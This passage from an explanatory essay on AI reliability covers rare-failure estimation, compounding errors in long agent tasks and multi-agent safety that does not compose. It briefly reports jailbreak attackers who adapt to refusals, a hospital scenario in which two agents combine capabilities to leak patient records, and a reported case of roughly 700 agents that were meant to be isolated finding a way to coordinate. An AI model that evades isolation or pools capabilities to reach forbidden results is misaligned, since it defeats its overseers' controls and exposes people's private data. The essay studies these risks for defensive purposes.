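This multiplication does not require the stages to be independent, because each factor is the probability of reaching one stage given that the reply has reached the one before. The whole estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply of that length.

The estimates depend heavily on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts from the vocabulary of a chosen language model, and switching to a different one changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. One Nvidia model's output ran to 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of one set of prompts and 0.9% of another. They therefore treat each probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and warn against reading it as a rate in real use. They claim accuracy only in the range they could check by direct sampling.

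Liu and colleagues estimate how often a model fails by copying partly written replies that seem likely to end in failure. Suppose a model has started 1,000 replies to a query, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten seem to be heading for a failure. The method replaces those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, reduces the other 990 to 500 that share the remaining 0.99, and lets the model continue them all. If 50 of the copies and none of the other replies end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.01/500, or one in 1,000. Because the original model writes every word, the estimate is correct on average, however well the method identifies the replies likely to fail.

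This helps when developers later widen their definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, then lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same samples. The true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates from two methods that aimed their sampling at the original definition were about 60% too low, while those from versions of the new method were off by 1% to 14%. A single run is still unreliable. For one story, the average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the true rate, but the spread between runs was larger than the rate itself.

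### How to score an estimate

Researchers who compare these methods have to decide how bad each kind of error is. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, one common penalty is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Estimates of zero are common for very rare failures because some methods never find an input that causes the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of penalties that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

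The researchers tested several methods on very small models, for which they had measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion trial inputs. Their own method, which also works in stages, did best or roughly tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method could do better. That method recombines parts of the model's internal activity as though they were independent, which they are not. It tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, which helps it under this penalty. The best method therefore depends on whether the developer is more worried about missing a danger or raising a false alarm. The ranking is also uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

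### When somebody is looking for the failure

All these estimates apply to queries drawn from a fixed distribution. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to people who do not adapt to the model's replies, and they note that real adversaries may adapt. If one wording in 10,000 produces a harmful answer, somebody who tries 100 wordings at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker who uses each refusal to choose the next attempt may do far better, and the one-in-10,000 rate does not show how much better.

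*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk from such an attacker depends on how many queries the attacker can make, so a single probability cannot describe it. Attackers can also reuse or publish a successful wording, so one discovery may lead to thousands of failures on the same day, and the calculation for independent queries would then be badly wrong.

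Developers can search for failures, and should if they want to repair them. But Eshra and colleagues point out that such a search shows where a model fails, not how probable the failure is. Jones and colleagues add that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others. Developers can still report how often a particular method of attack succeeds within, say, 100 attempts. That figure applies only to the method tested, and a better attack could succeed more often against the same model.

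## Long AI tasks divided into small checked steps

A failure that occurs once in a thousand replies matters much more when a task needs a thousand correct replies in a row. AI agents often work this way, with each step building on the one before. If every step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the agent cannot repair an error, it completes 100 steps with probability

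0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If steps fail independently, the chance that an agent completes them all is the product of the chances for each step, as with gearbox parts in series. That chance drops to about one half after 69 steps at 99% success per step, 693 steps at 99.9%, and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a tiny improvement on short tests can therefore hide a large gain in the length of task a model can finish.

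Voting can achieve a similar gain without a better model. If the agent attempts every step three times and keeps the majority answer, and errors are independent, a step fails with probability 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.0003, and all 100 steps succeed with probability 0.97. Voting among whole programs helped much less than it would have if their errors had been independent, because the programs shared faults. Voting on small steps lets the agent correct an error before the next step builds on it.

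### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway station. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D discs takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models usually managed five or six discs, and their success rate then dropped to zero. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attempted 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves, with this method:

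1. Each call to the language model makes one move. The prompt contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns its move and the new position, which goes into the next prompt.
2. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

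They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. They chose it by measuring the error rates of several models on a sample of moves and projecting what the full puzzle would cost with each. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable. The full run took more than three million calls, and they estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

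Every move was correct. Without voting, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,050 errors in a puzzle of this length.

### How the required lead grows

Let p be the probability that a reply is right, and suppose that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of replies in which the wrong answer wins by k votes, and exchange right and wrong throughout. The right answer now wins, and the new sequence has k more right replies and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The same holds for every such sequence. With r = (1 − p)/p, the right answer therefore wins with probability

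1 / (1 + rᵏ)

The chance that all s steps are right is this value to the power s, or roughly e^(−s·rᵏ). For that to be at least t, the lead must satisfy

k ≥ (ln s − ln(−ln t)) / ln(1/r)

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the length of the task. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

| Right replies | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
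|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The method depends on small steps. If one reply covered 1,000 moves and each move was right 99% of the time, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely right, and getting several that agreed would take a very long time.

### Why the puzzle suited the method

The derivation assumes that replies to the same prompt fail independently. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. At an error rate near one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and if certain moves had always caused them, both runs would have had errors on the same moves.

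The full run contained some shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on one or two moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such moves when they included long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of the extra shared errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

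As with whole programs, voting makes an error more likely on a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way, and one such step would probably cause a million-step task to fail.

Models that reason before answering may be more exposed to this problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be the same when reasoning was on.

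The puzzle also has a known strategy that always works, so a million correct moves are certain to solve it. Each move has an exact specification, with one right answer that the program can compare character by character. The position of the discs contains all the information the next call needs. Each step therefore guarantees exactly what the next step assumes, a property that the separately verified collision-avoidance networks lacked.

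Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle and that they tested only whether models can carry out a plan. They have also had models propose and vote on ways to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Most real tasks do not come with a count of steps. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of this human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. With a half-life of h, it completes a task of length t with probability

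2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate. If the agent completes tasks of length h with 50% success, it completes tasks of length h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h, with 80% success. For 99% success, the length is about h/70.

METR's figures were roughly compatible with this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 50% on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of about one to four. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives ratios between 1:4 and 1:6, so success on short tasks was somewhat worse than a half-life model implies. Ord offered the model as a simple starting point and did not claim the failure rate was exactly constant.

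In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, e^(−(t/c)ᵏ), where c sets the time scale and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. The analysis estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

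The choice of curve matters most at high reliability because, as with the steel shafts, curves that nearly agree in the middle of the data have very different tails. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task would reach 99% success on tasks of about 9 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about 30 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it can put the 99% length 20 times higher.

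The apparent decline may also come from mixing tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Although the failure rate is constant within every task, the average success rate falls to 80% for tasks of 38 minutes, 50% at 2.6 hours and 25% only at about ten hours, because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. The 80% length is a quarter of the 50% length, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

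Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like METR's cannot distinguish such a mixture from a declining rate, or even rule out a rising one. Repeated attempts at the same task help because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao found no evidence of a declining rate in two releases of METR's data, but did find signs of a rising one for the strongest models. These signs appeared for all five such models in the older release. In the newer release, they disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

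These conclusions assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps given as a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Assuming a constant error rate per step is therefore unsafe even when the steps are uniform, because adding later steps can make the earlier ones less reliable.

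The same experiment supports dividing the task. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. But to divide a task this way, somebody has to know that the intermediate value is correct.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent usually keeps a record of its earlier steps in view, including the wrong ones. To test the effect of this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without reasoning, even the best model in the first group tested fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

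Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of errors from the effect of length by writing artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, even when they only had to update the last total they had given. Very large models performed well with a long, correct history but not with a faulty one. Removing old turns from view helped, but taking a majority vote on each turn made little difference, perhaps because every vote relied on the same faulty history.

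Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models tested. It also allowed much longer calculations. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with a success rate of at least 80%.

Later work shows that reasoning does not always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution and asked them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on that set (89% to 88%) but fell from 88% to 82% on another. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not generally remove the effect.

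If a task tolerates no errors, this tendency makes no difference, because the first error ruins it. For a given average error rate, clustering makes a perfect run more likely. In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), models revise a user interface five times in a row. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75% of single turns. If turns were independent, it would have passed all five in 23% of sequences, but it did so in 37%. All eight models passed more full sequences than they would if turns were independent, possibly because some tasks are easier than others.

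Clustering of errors matters when an agent could still recover. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of that ratio must reflect hard tasks, on which agents make many errors anyway. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered more often, because error messages and tests exposed mistakes they had missed.

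Without such feedback, a checker has to recognise a bad step by reading it. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in only 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model to do this and used it to choose among several complete attempts. Success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 82% to 90%, so imperfect checking can still help considerably, though it is far less exact than the comparison that made a million moves possible.

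### Steps that nobody can list in advance

In some long tasks, an agent could write down all the operations at the outset. In others, it must read the result of one command before it can choose the next. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, call the number of such unavoidable turns a task's depth. The Towers of Hanoi has hardly any depth, since a short script can produce every move. Many supposedly long test tasks also have little depth. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model solved in six existing collections, 94% needed no more than three turns.

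Huang and colleagues built 105 deeper tasks from real software. Each task has several segments, and each segment has a step where the usual approach fails for a reason that can be found only by running the software. Six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each completed fewer than half of the tasks. Pass rates of 74% to 88% per segment compound to between about 16% and 46% over six segments. An automatic test checks each segment, but its author could write the test only after doing the work.

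Connecting the stages is hard for stronger models too. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding tool scored only about a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's coding tool, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model.

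An agent can also fail by carrying out each step of a faulty plan correctly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. A checker that checked only whether the account had a new name and the message had gone out would have approved both steps.

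Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to classify the faults. The typical fault occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of these no agent acted on the contradiction. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

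### Software with machine-checked parts

For software, formal proof is a stronger check on each step than voting. In the programming language Dafny, a developer writes a contract for each function, and a verifier proves that the function fulfils it, relying only on the contracts of the functions it calls. The proofs for the individual functions together cover the whole program, without assuming that errors are independent. If a language model writes the code, its error rate affects how many attempts it needs but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

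Getting a proof accepted can be difficult. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models prepared 303 C functions for another verifier, VeriFast. VeriFast accepted 31% of the results overall, and about 12% for functions with loops or several processes running at once. Gemini 2.5 did best of the three, so newer models may do much better.

An accepted proof also covers only what the contract states. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes generated Dafny programs whose expected results appear only as runtime checks, which Dafny assumes will pass when it verifies the code. Verification then shows that the code is well formed and will finish, but not that its answers are right, so a medical dose calculator could pass and still return the wrong dose.

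Developers can avoid writing formal contracts by having a language model summarise each function in plain English and then check the functions that call it against the summary. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tests this method for finding memory errors in C programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the summaries reduced false alarms from 153 to 96, and the model still found all 897 faulty cases. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, false alarms also fell, but missed errors rose from 4 to 25. If a summary leaves out a condition, the mistake can affect every function that relies on that summary, and checking those functions one at a time against it will not reveal the omission.

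## AI agents that are safe alone and unsafe together

Developers often divide a long task among several AI agents, each with its own tools and instructions, and may then check the agents one at a time, as a factory checks parts. Suppose a hospital uses one agent that can read patients' records but cannot send anything outside the hospital, and another that can email anyone but cannot open the records itself. Neither can leak a record by itself, so both pass a test for leaks. But if they can exchange messages, the first can pass any patient's record to the second, which can email it outside the hospital.

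Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states as a theorem that two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one. A set is safe if an agent that has those capabilities can never reach a forbidden result. The smallest example has two capabilities, A and B, a forbidden result F, and one rule: A and B together yield F. An agent with only A or only B cannot reach F, but the two agents together can.

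### Working out what agents can do together

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that agents with that set can eventually reach. To calculate it, an engineer applies every rule whose conditions are all met, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera demonstrates the calculation on the harmless task of booking a trip to Paris. The starting set contains two capabilities, reading the customer's request and looking up their profile.

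| Round | Conditions now met | Capabilities added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | Profile, flight search and hotel search | Price comparison |
| 3 | Price comparison and visa check | Flight booking |
| 3 | Price comparison | Hotel booking |
| 4 | Flight booking and hotel booking | Itinerary |
| 4 | Flight booking | Travel insurance |
| 4 | Hotel booking | Local activities |
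| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking and insurance | Discounted package |

A sixth round adds nothing, so the closure contains twelve capabilities.

Now suppose two agents each have one of the two starting capabilities. The agent that reads the request can reach the two searches and the visa check, but it cannot compare prices without the profile. The agent with the profile cannot reach any other capability. If the company forbids AI agents to book flights, each agent passes the safety check on its own, but together they can book a flight in the third round.

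The failure requires a rule with more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, an engineer could trace any forbidden result back to one starting capability. The agent with that capability could reach the result alone, so checking each agent separately would be enough.

### What the theorem adds

Spera concedes that the effect is well known. Logicians have long studied rules of the form "A and B imply F", and researchers on concurrent processes know the same structure. Security specialists have worked for decades on attackers who combine permissions. Spera claims that the application to AI agents and the methods built on it are new.

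Two of the additional theorems are wrong. One implies that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, but in the smallest example, B adds one capability to an empty set and two to a set that contains A. According to the other, checking whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe, is computationally hard. But the check requires computing only one closure for the whole set and one for each version with a capability removed. Neither error affects the main theorem, which readers can check by hand.

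The paper's results are less discouraging than its title, because engineers can still check the combined set of capabilities. A single closure calculation is fast even for a long list of rules. Adding a capability never makes a result unreachable, so if the full set is safe, every smaller group of agents is safe too. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, and one successful check covers them all. But the check needs a complete list of capabilities and rules, which nobody has for learned agents. Spera, who works for the company Minerva CQ and whose methods are covered by a provisional patent, has a commercial interest in such checks.

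To find out how common joint conditions are, Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks that require several tools. In 383 runs (42.6%), at least one step needed two or more capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in the first collection, where an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and 36.5% in the second. Spera has yet to repeat the analysis on two more collections.

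The figure shows that the kind of rule the theorem needs is common, but it is very little evidence of danger. Most useful work includes steps that need more than one thing. Booking a flight, for example, requires both a date and a means of payment. Spera did not count how many of the 383 runs could have led to a forbidden result, and did not link the figure to any accident. A fairer way to estimate the risk would be to list forbidden results and count how often separately approved agents could reach one together.

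### The same agents in a different order

Spera's model covers only what agents can do, but how they exchange information can also matter. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the structure of this exchange determines safety and fairness, not the models' size or alignment. They had language models decide on 5,760 invented loan applications, one for each combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes.

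Four agents based on the same model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential version, each agent saw the earlier agents' answers, and the last agent made the decision. In the parallel version, the four answered separately and another copy of the model, acting as a judge, combined their answers. The table shows how much the approval rate varied when only the speaking order changed. Bajaj and colleagues tested all 24 orders for the two Llama models and eight for Qwen.

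| Model | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives narrower ranges, starting at 67% for the smallest model and spanning 14 points for the larger ones. In both sets of figures, the speaking order greatly affected applicants' chances of approval, which were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

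Bajaj and colleagues call their second failure a cascade, in which early judgements spread because later agents treat them as evidence. Agents based on the smallest model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With the larger models, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Refusals rose by 23% when an earlier agent described a risk in terms such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" instead of describing the same data neutrally.

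Even an agreement rate of 99.9% does not show whether interaction contributed to the agreement, because copies of one model would often agree even without seeing one another's answers. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest a useful test, which is to remove the interaction and see how the failure changes. If the failure stays the same, the group inherited it from its members. If it becomes rarer or milder, the interaction had amplified it, and if it disappears, the interaction had created it.

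It also seems to conflict with the claim that tests of single agents cannot reveal the problem. The first agent decides before any interaction. If the others nearly always repeat its decision, the group's approval rate is roughly that of the role that speaks first, and a developer could measure it by testing each role alone. Bajaj and colleagues say that the roles' separate approval rates differed much less than the groups' did, which is hard to reconcile with almost perfect agreement.

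In the third failure, the system looks fair because it barely screens applicants. A common fairness measure compares approval rates between demographic groups, so a lender that approves everybody passes it perfectly. The parallel version of the smallest model approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The sequential version distinguished more between applicants, approving 73% of those with low scores and 88% of those with high scores. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the parallel version distinguished just as well, approving 75% and 90%.

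The experiments therefore support only part of the argument. The same agents with the same instructions gave very different results in different arrangements, so a developer who tests one arrangement learns little about another. But the results also depended on model size, since order had a much smaller effect in the larger models and only the smallest approved nearly everyone.

### Do other experiments find the same?

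Speaking order also matters outside lending. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debated 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. When the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. However, the group's accuracy changed only from 68.8% with the stronger model first to 66.4% with it last. Both figures are higher than the 62.3% the stronger model scored alone.

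In *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents schedule meetings, agents that spoke first gave away more private information, but speaking first had little effect on the quality of the schedules.

The best evidence on cascades comes from Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They ran 168,480 agents based on 13 models. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could not see other agents' choices. In others, each agent saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in half of these groups the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the list.

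In all 13 models, seeing the counts pulled recommendations away from what independent agents chose. With the sorted list, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. In a similar experiment from 2006, groups of people moved back towards their independent preferences in 15 of 16 cases. The AI groups did not do so consistently. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to different songs and chose which to download.

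Hashemi and colleagues contradict Bajaj and colleagues on scale, finding that more capable models were less susceptible. Models' scores on a general capability index had a rank correlation of −0.85 with the distortion in the sorted-list groups. GPT-5's distortion in those groups was close to the human level, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as large. Song recommendations have no correct answer, so the result does not settle how more capable agents would treat another agent's mistake about a loan.

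Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, did use questions with correct answers. They showed each of 12 open models the replies of seven supposed participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned before answering, far less often than in the almost complete cascade of the loan experiment. Adding a dissenter who gave the correct answer helped surprisingly little. When the seven belonged to the model's own group, the models followed them 16.7% of the time without a dissenter, 16.4% with one from the same group, and 21.4% with one from another group.

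*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models and found that other agents' agreement misled a model that had been right more easily than it corrected one that had been wrong. Conformity would do less harm if agreement corrected errors as often as it introduced them.

### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, who ran the launch interceptor experiment with John Knight, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system and its controls. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes safety from reliability, because parts that all work as specified can still cause an accident. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they could. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched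 off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

On this view, an accident happens because the system's controls failed to enforce some constraint, such as "no engine shutdown before landing". Leveson's method of analysis, known as STPA, looks for such gaps in four steps. For the hospital's two agents, they might go as follows:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here, a dangerous condition is a patient's record in a message addressed outside the hospital.
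2. They draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Staff instruct the agents, the agents instruct each other and their tools, and logs tell the staff what happened.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. "Send this text" is dangerous if the text comes from a record.
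4. They work out how each dangerous command could come about, even if every part works as specified. The email agent cannot tell where a text came from, so the hospital could label all text from records and have the email system block it.

Separate tests of the two agents would have missed this problem because it exists only in the connection between them. But the analysis depends on people thinking of the right scenarios, and it doesn't produce a failure rate. Engineers can use it to decide what to control and test, but they still need evidence that the label survives when an agent rewrites the text.

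### When parts can be studied separately

Engineers often need to study a system one part at a time, and Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) when they can. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a longer time the others affect it only through their overall state.

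Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures within a room even out in hours, while differences between rooms last for days. An engineer can study one room for an hour and ignore the rest of the building. The engineer needs only the average temperature of each room to predict temperatures over the next week.

For a group of agents, a simple calculation shows how much the strength of the connections matters. Suppose that each wrong message causes other agents to send r further wrong messages on average. If r is below 1, one original error leads to a total of

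1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

wrong messages. With r at 0.1 the total is 1.1, so tests of the separate agents give nearly the right error rate. With r at 0.9 it is 10, and the separate tests are too optimistic by a factor of ten. If r is 1 or more, the errors can keep multiplying until they have reached most of the group.

Agents that exchange few messages can still be strongly connected, however. Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved their results for linear systems, and Spera's rule is not linear, because neither A nor B alone has any effect on F, but together they produce it completely. The hospital's agents might exchange one message a year and otherwise behave independently, but that message could still contain a patient's record.

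### Can better contracts restore component checks?

In Spera's own model, a stricter component check repairs the failure, although Spera writes that better component design cannot. Engineers choose a set of capabilities whose closure contains nothing forbidden, then require every agent to stay within that set. However many agents they combine, the group's capabilities also stay within the set, so no combination can reach a forbidden result. In the Paris example, reading requests, the two searches and the visa check form such a set, and no number of agents limited to these four capabilities can book a flight.

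This is a contract, like those for the brake controller and its sensor. Like a worst-case tolerance, it is safe but restrictive. The agents can no longer compare prices or book hotels, although the company had not forbidden either.

Limiting interaction can also help. When the loan agents answered separately, the order effect disappeared, and with the 70-billion-parameter model the group still distinguished good risks from bad ones. Bajaj and colleagues want developers to test many arrangements before release, but four agents have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so choosing an arrangement in which order cannot matter is often more practical. Separate answers do not remove errors that all the agents share, the old problem with voting among programs. Developers would also lose some benefits of communication. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs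 Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), only groups in which every agent could talk to every other consistently reached consensus.

The quality of the components still matters. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) traced a failure that appeared only in a multi-agent system to the system's weakest agent, and found that delegating to equally strong agents added almost no errors.

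These remedies work only if the agents stay within their limits. Engineers can enforce some limits outside the model, for example by not giving an agent the password to the records. But they cannot list everything a learned agent might do with its tools, so they may overlook a connection between agents. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and coordinate. A safety argument that relies on isolation therefore needs tests of the barriers between agents as well as tests of the agents themselves.

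## Attempts to make AI itself out of small understood parts

Engineers struggle to write contracts for AI agents because nobody can list everything a learned model might do. They would avoid much of this difficulty if the AI consisted of small parts they understood, as a gearbox does. They could build the AI from such parts, or train a network in the usual way and then break it down into them.

### Building from parts

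In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposed building AI by composing simpler systems with as little "Magic" as possible. Magic is its word for any computation that works without anybody knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning. Developers would keep track of where they used Magic and why. Conjecture compares this with the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe memory access by default. Programmers who want to give up that guarantee in a section of code have to mark that section "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look.

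The finished system is meant to reason roughly as people do, with roughly human abilities and human ways of failing. Conjecture argues that society has long experience of keeping human failures within acceptable limits, while existing laws and institutions rest on the assumption that nobody has superhuman abilities. It aims to build a system whose abilities engineers can bound in advance. It does not claim that the system would be safe without supervision or in the hands of a malicious user.

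Suppose a firm wants a program to pay its invoices. A learned part reads the supplier and the amount from a scan, and ordinary code pays only if both match an unpaid order. The learned part is Magic, but no misreading can make the firm pay more than it ordered. Now suppose the program must also decide what to order. Ordinary code has nothing exact to check that decision against, and most of the useful ability is in the learned part. In this case, keeping track of the Magic shows where the risk is but does not limit it.

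Conjecture accepts that its path to general AI would be slower. It also concedes that the learned chess program AlphaZero is more powerful and in some sense simpler than Deep Blue, which required a lot of work by hand. The main objection to the proposal is that if end-to-end training gives more ability for less human effort, a developer who insists on understood parts will fall behind those who don't.

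Conjecture published few technical details because it did not want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. But the leading models are still large networks trained end to end, so most researchers who want understood parts start with a trained network.

### How neurons can share concepts

The natural parts of a network are its neurons, the nodes in its hidden layers. Researchers found early on that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property they call polysemanticity. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

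Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so each neuron helps represent two concepts. With 10,000 neurons there are about 50 million such pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

The drawback is interference. Suppose a later part of the network detects a cat by averaging neurons 1 and 2. A cat gives an average of 1, while a chair or a loaf alone gives 0.5. But a picture with both a chair and a loaf also gives an average of 1, even though it contains no cat. The encoding works well as long as chairs and loaves rarely appear together, so a network like this could pass nearly every ordinary test and still fail on an unusual combination.

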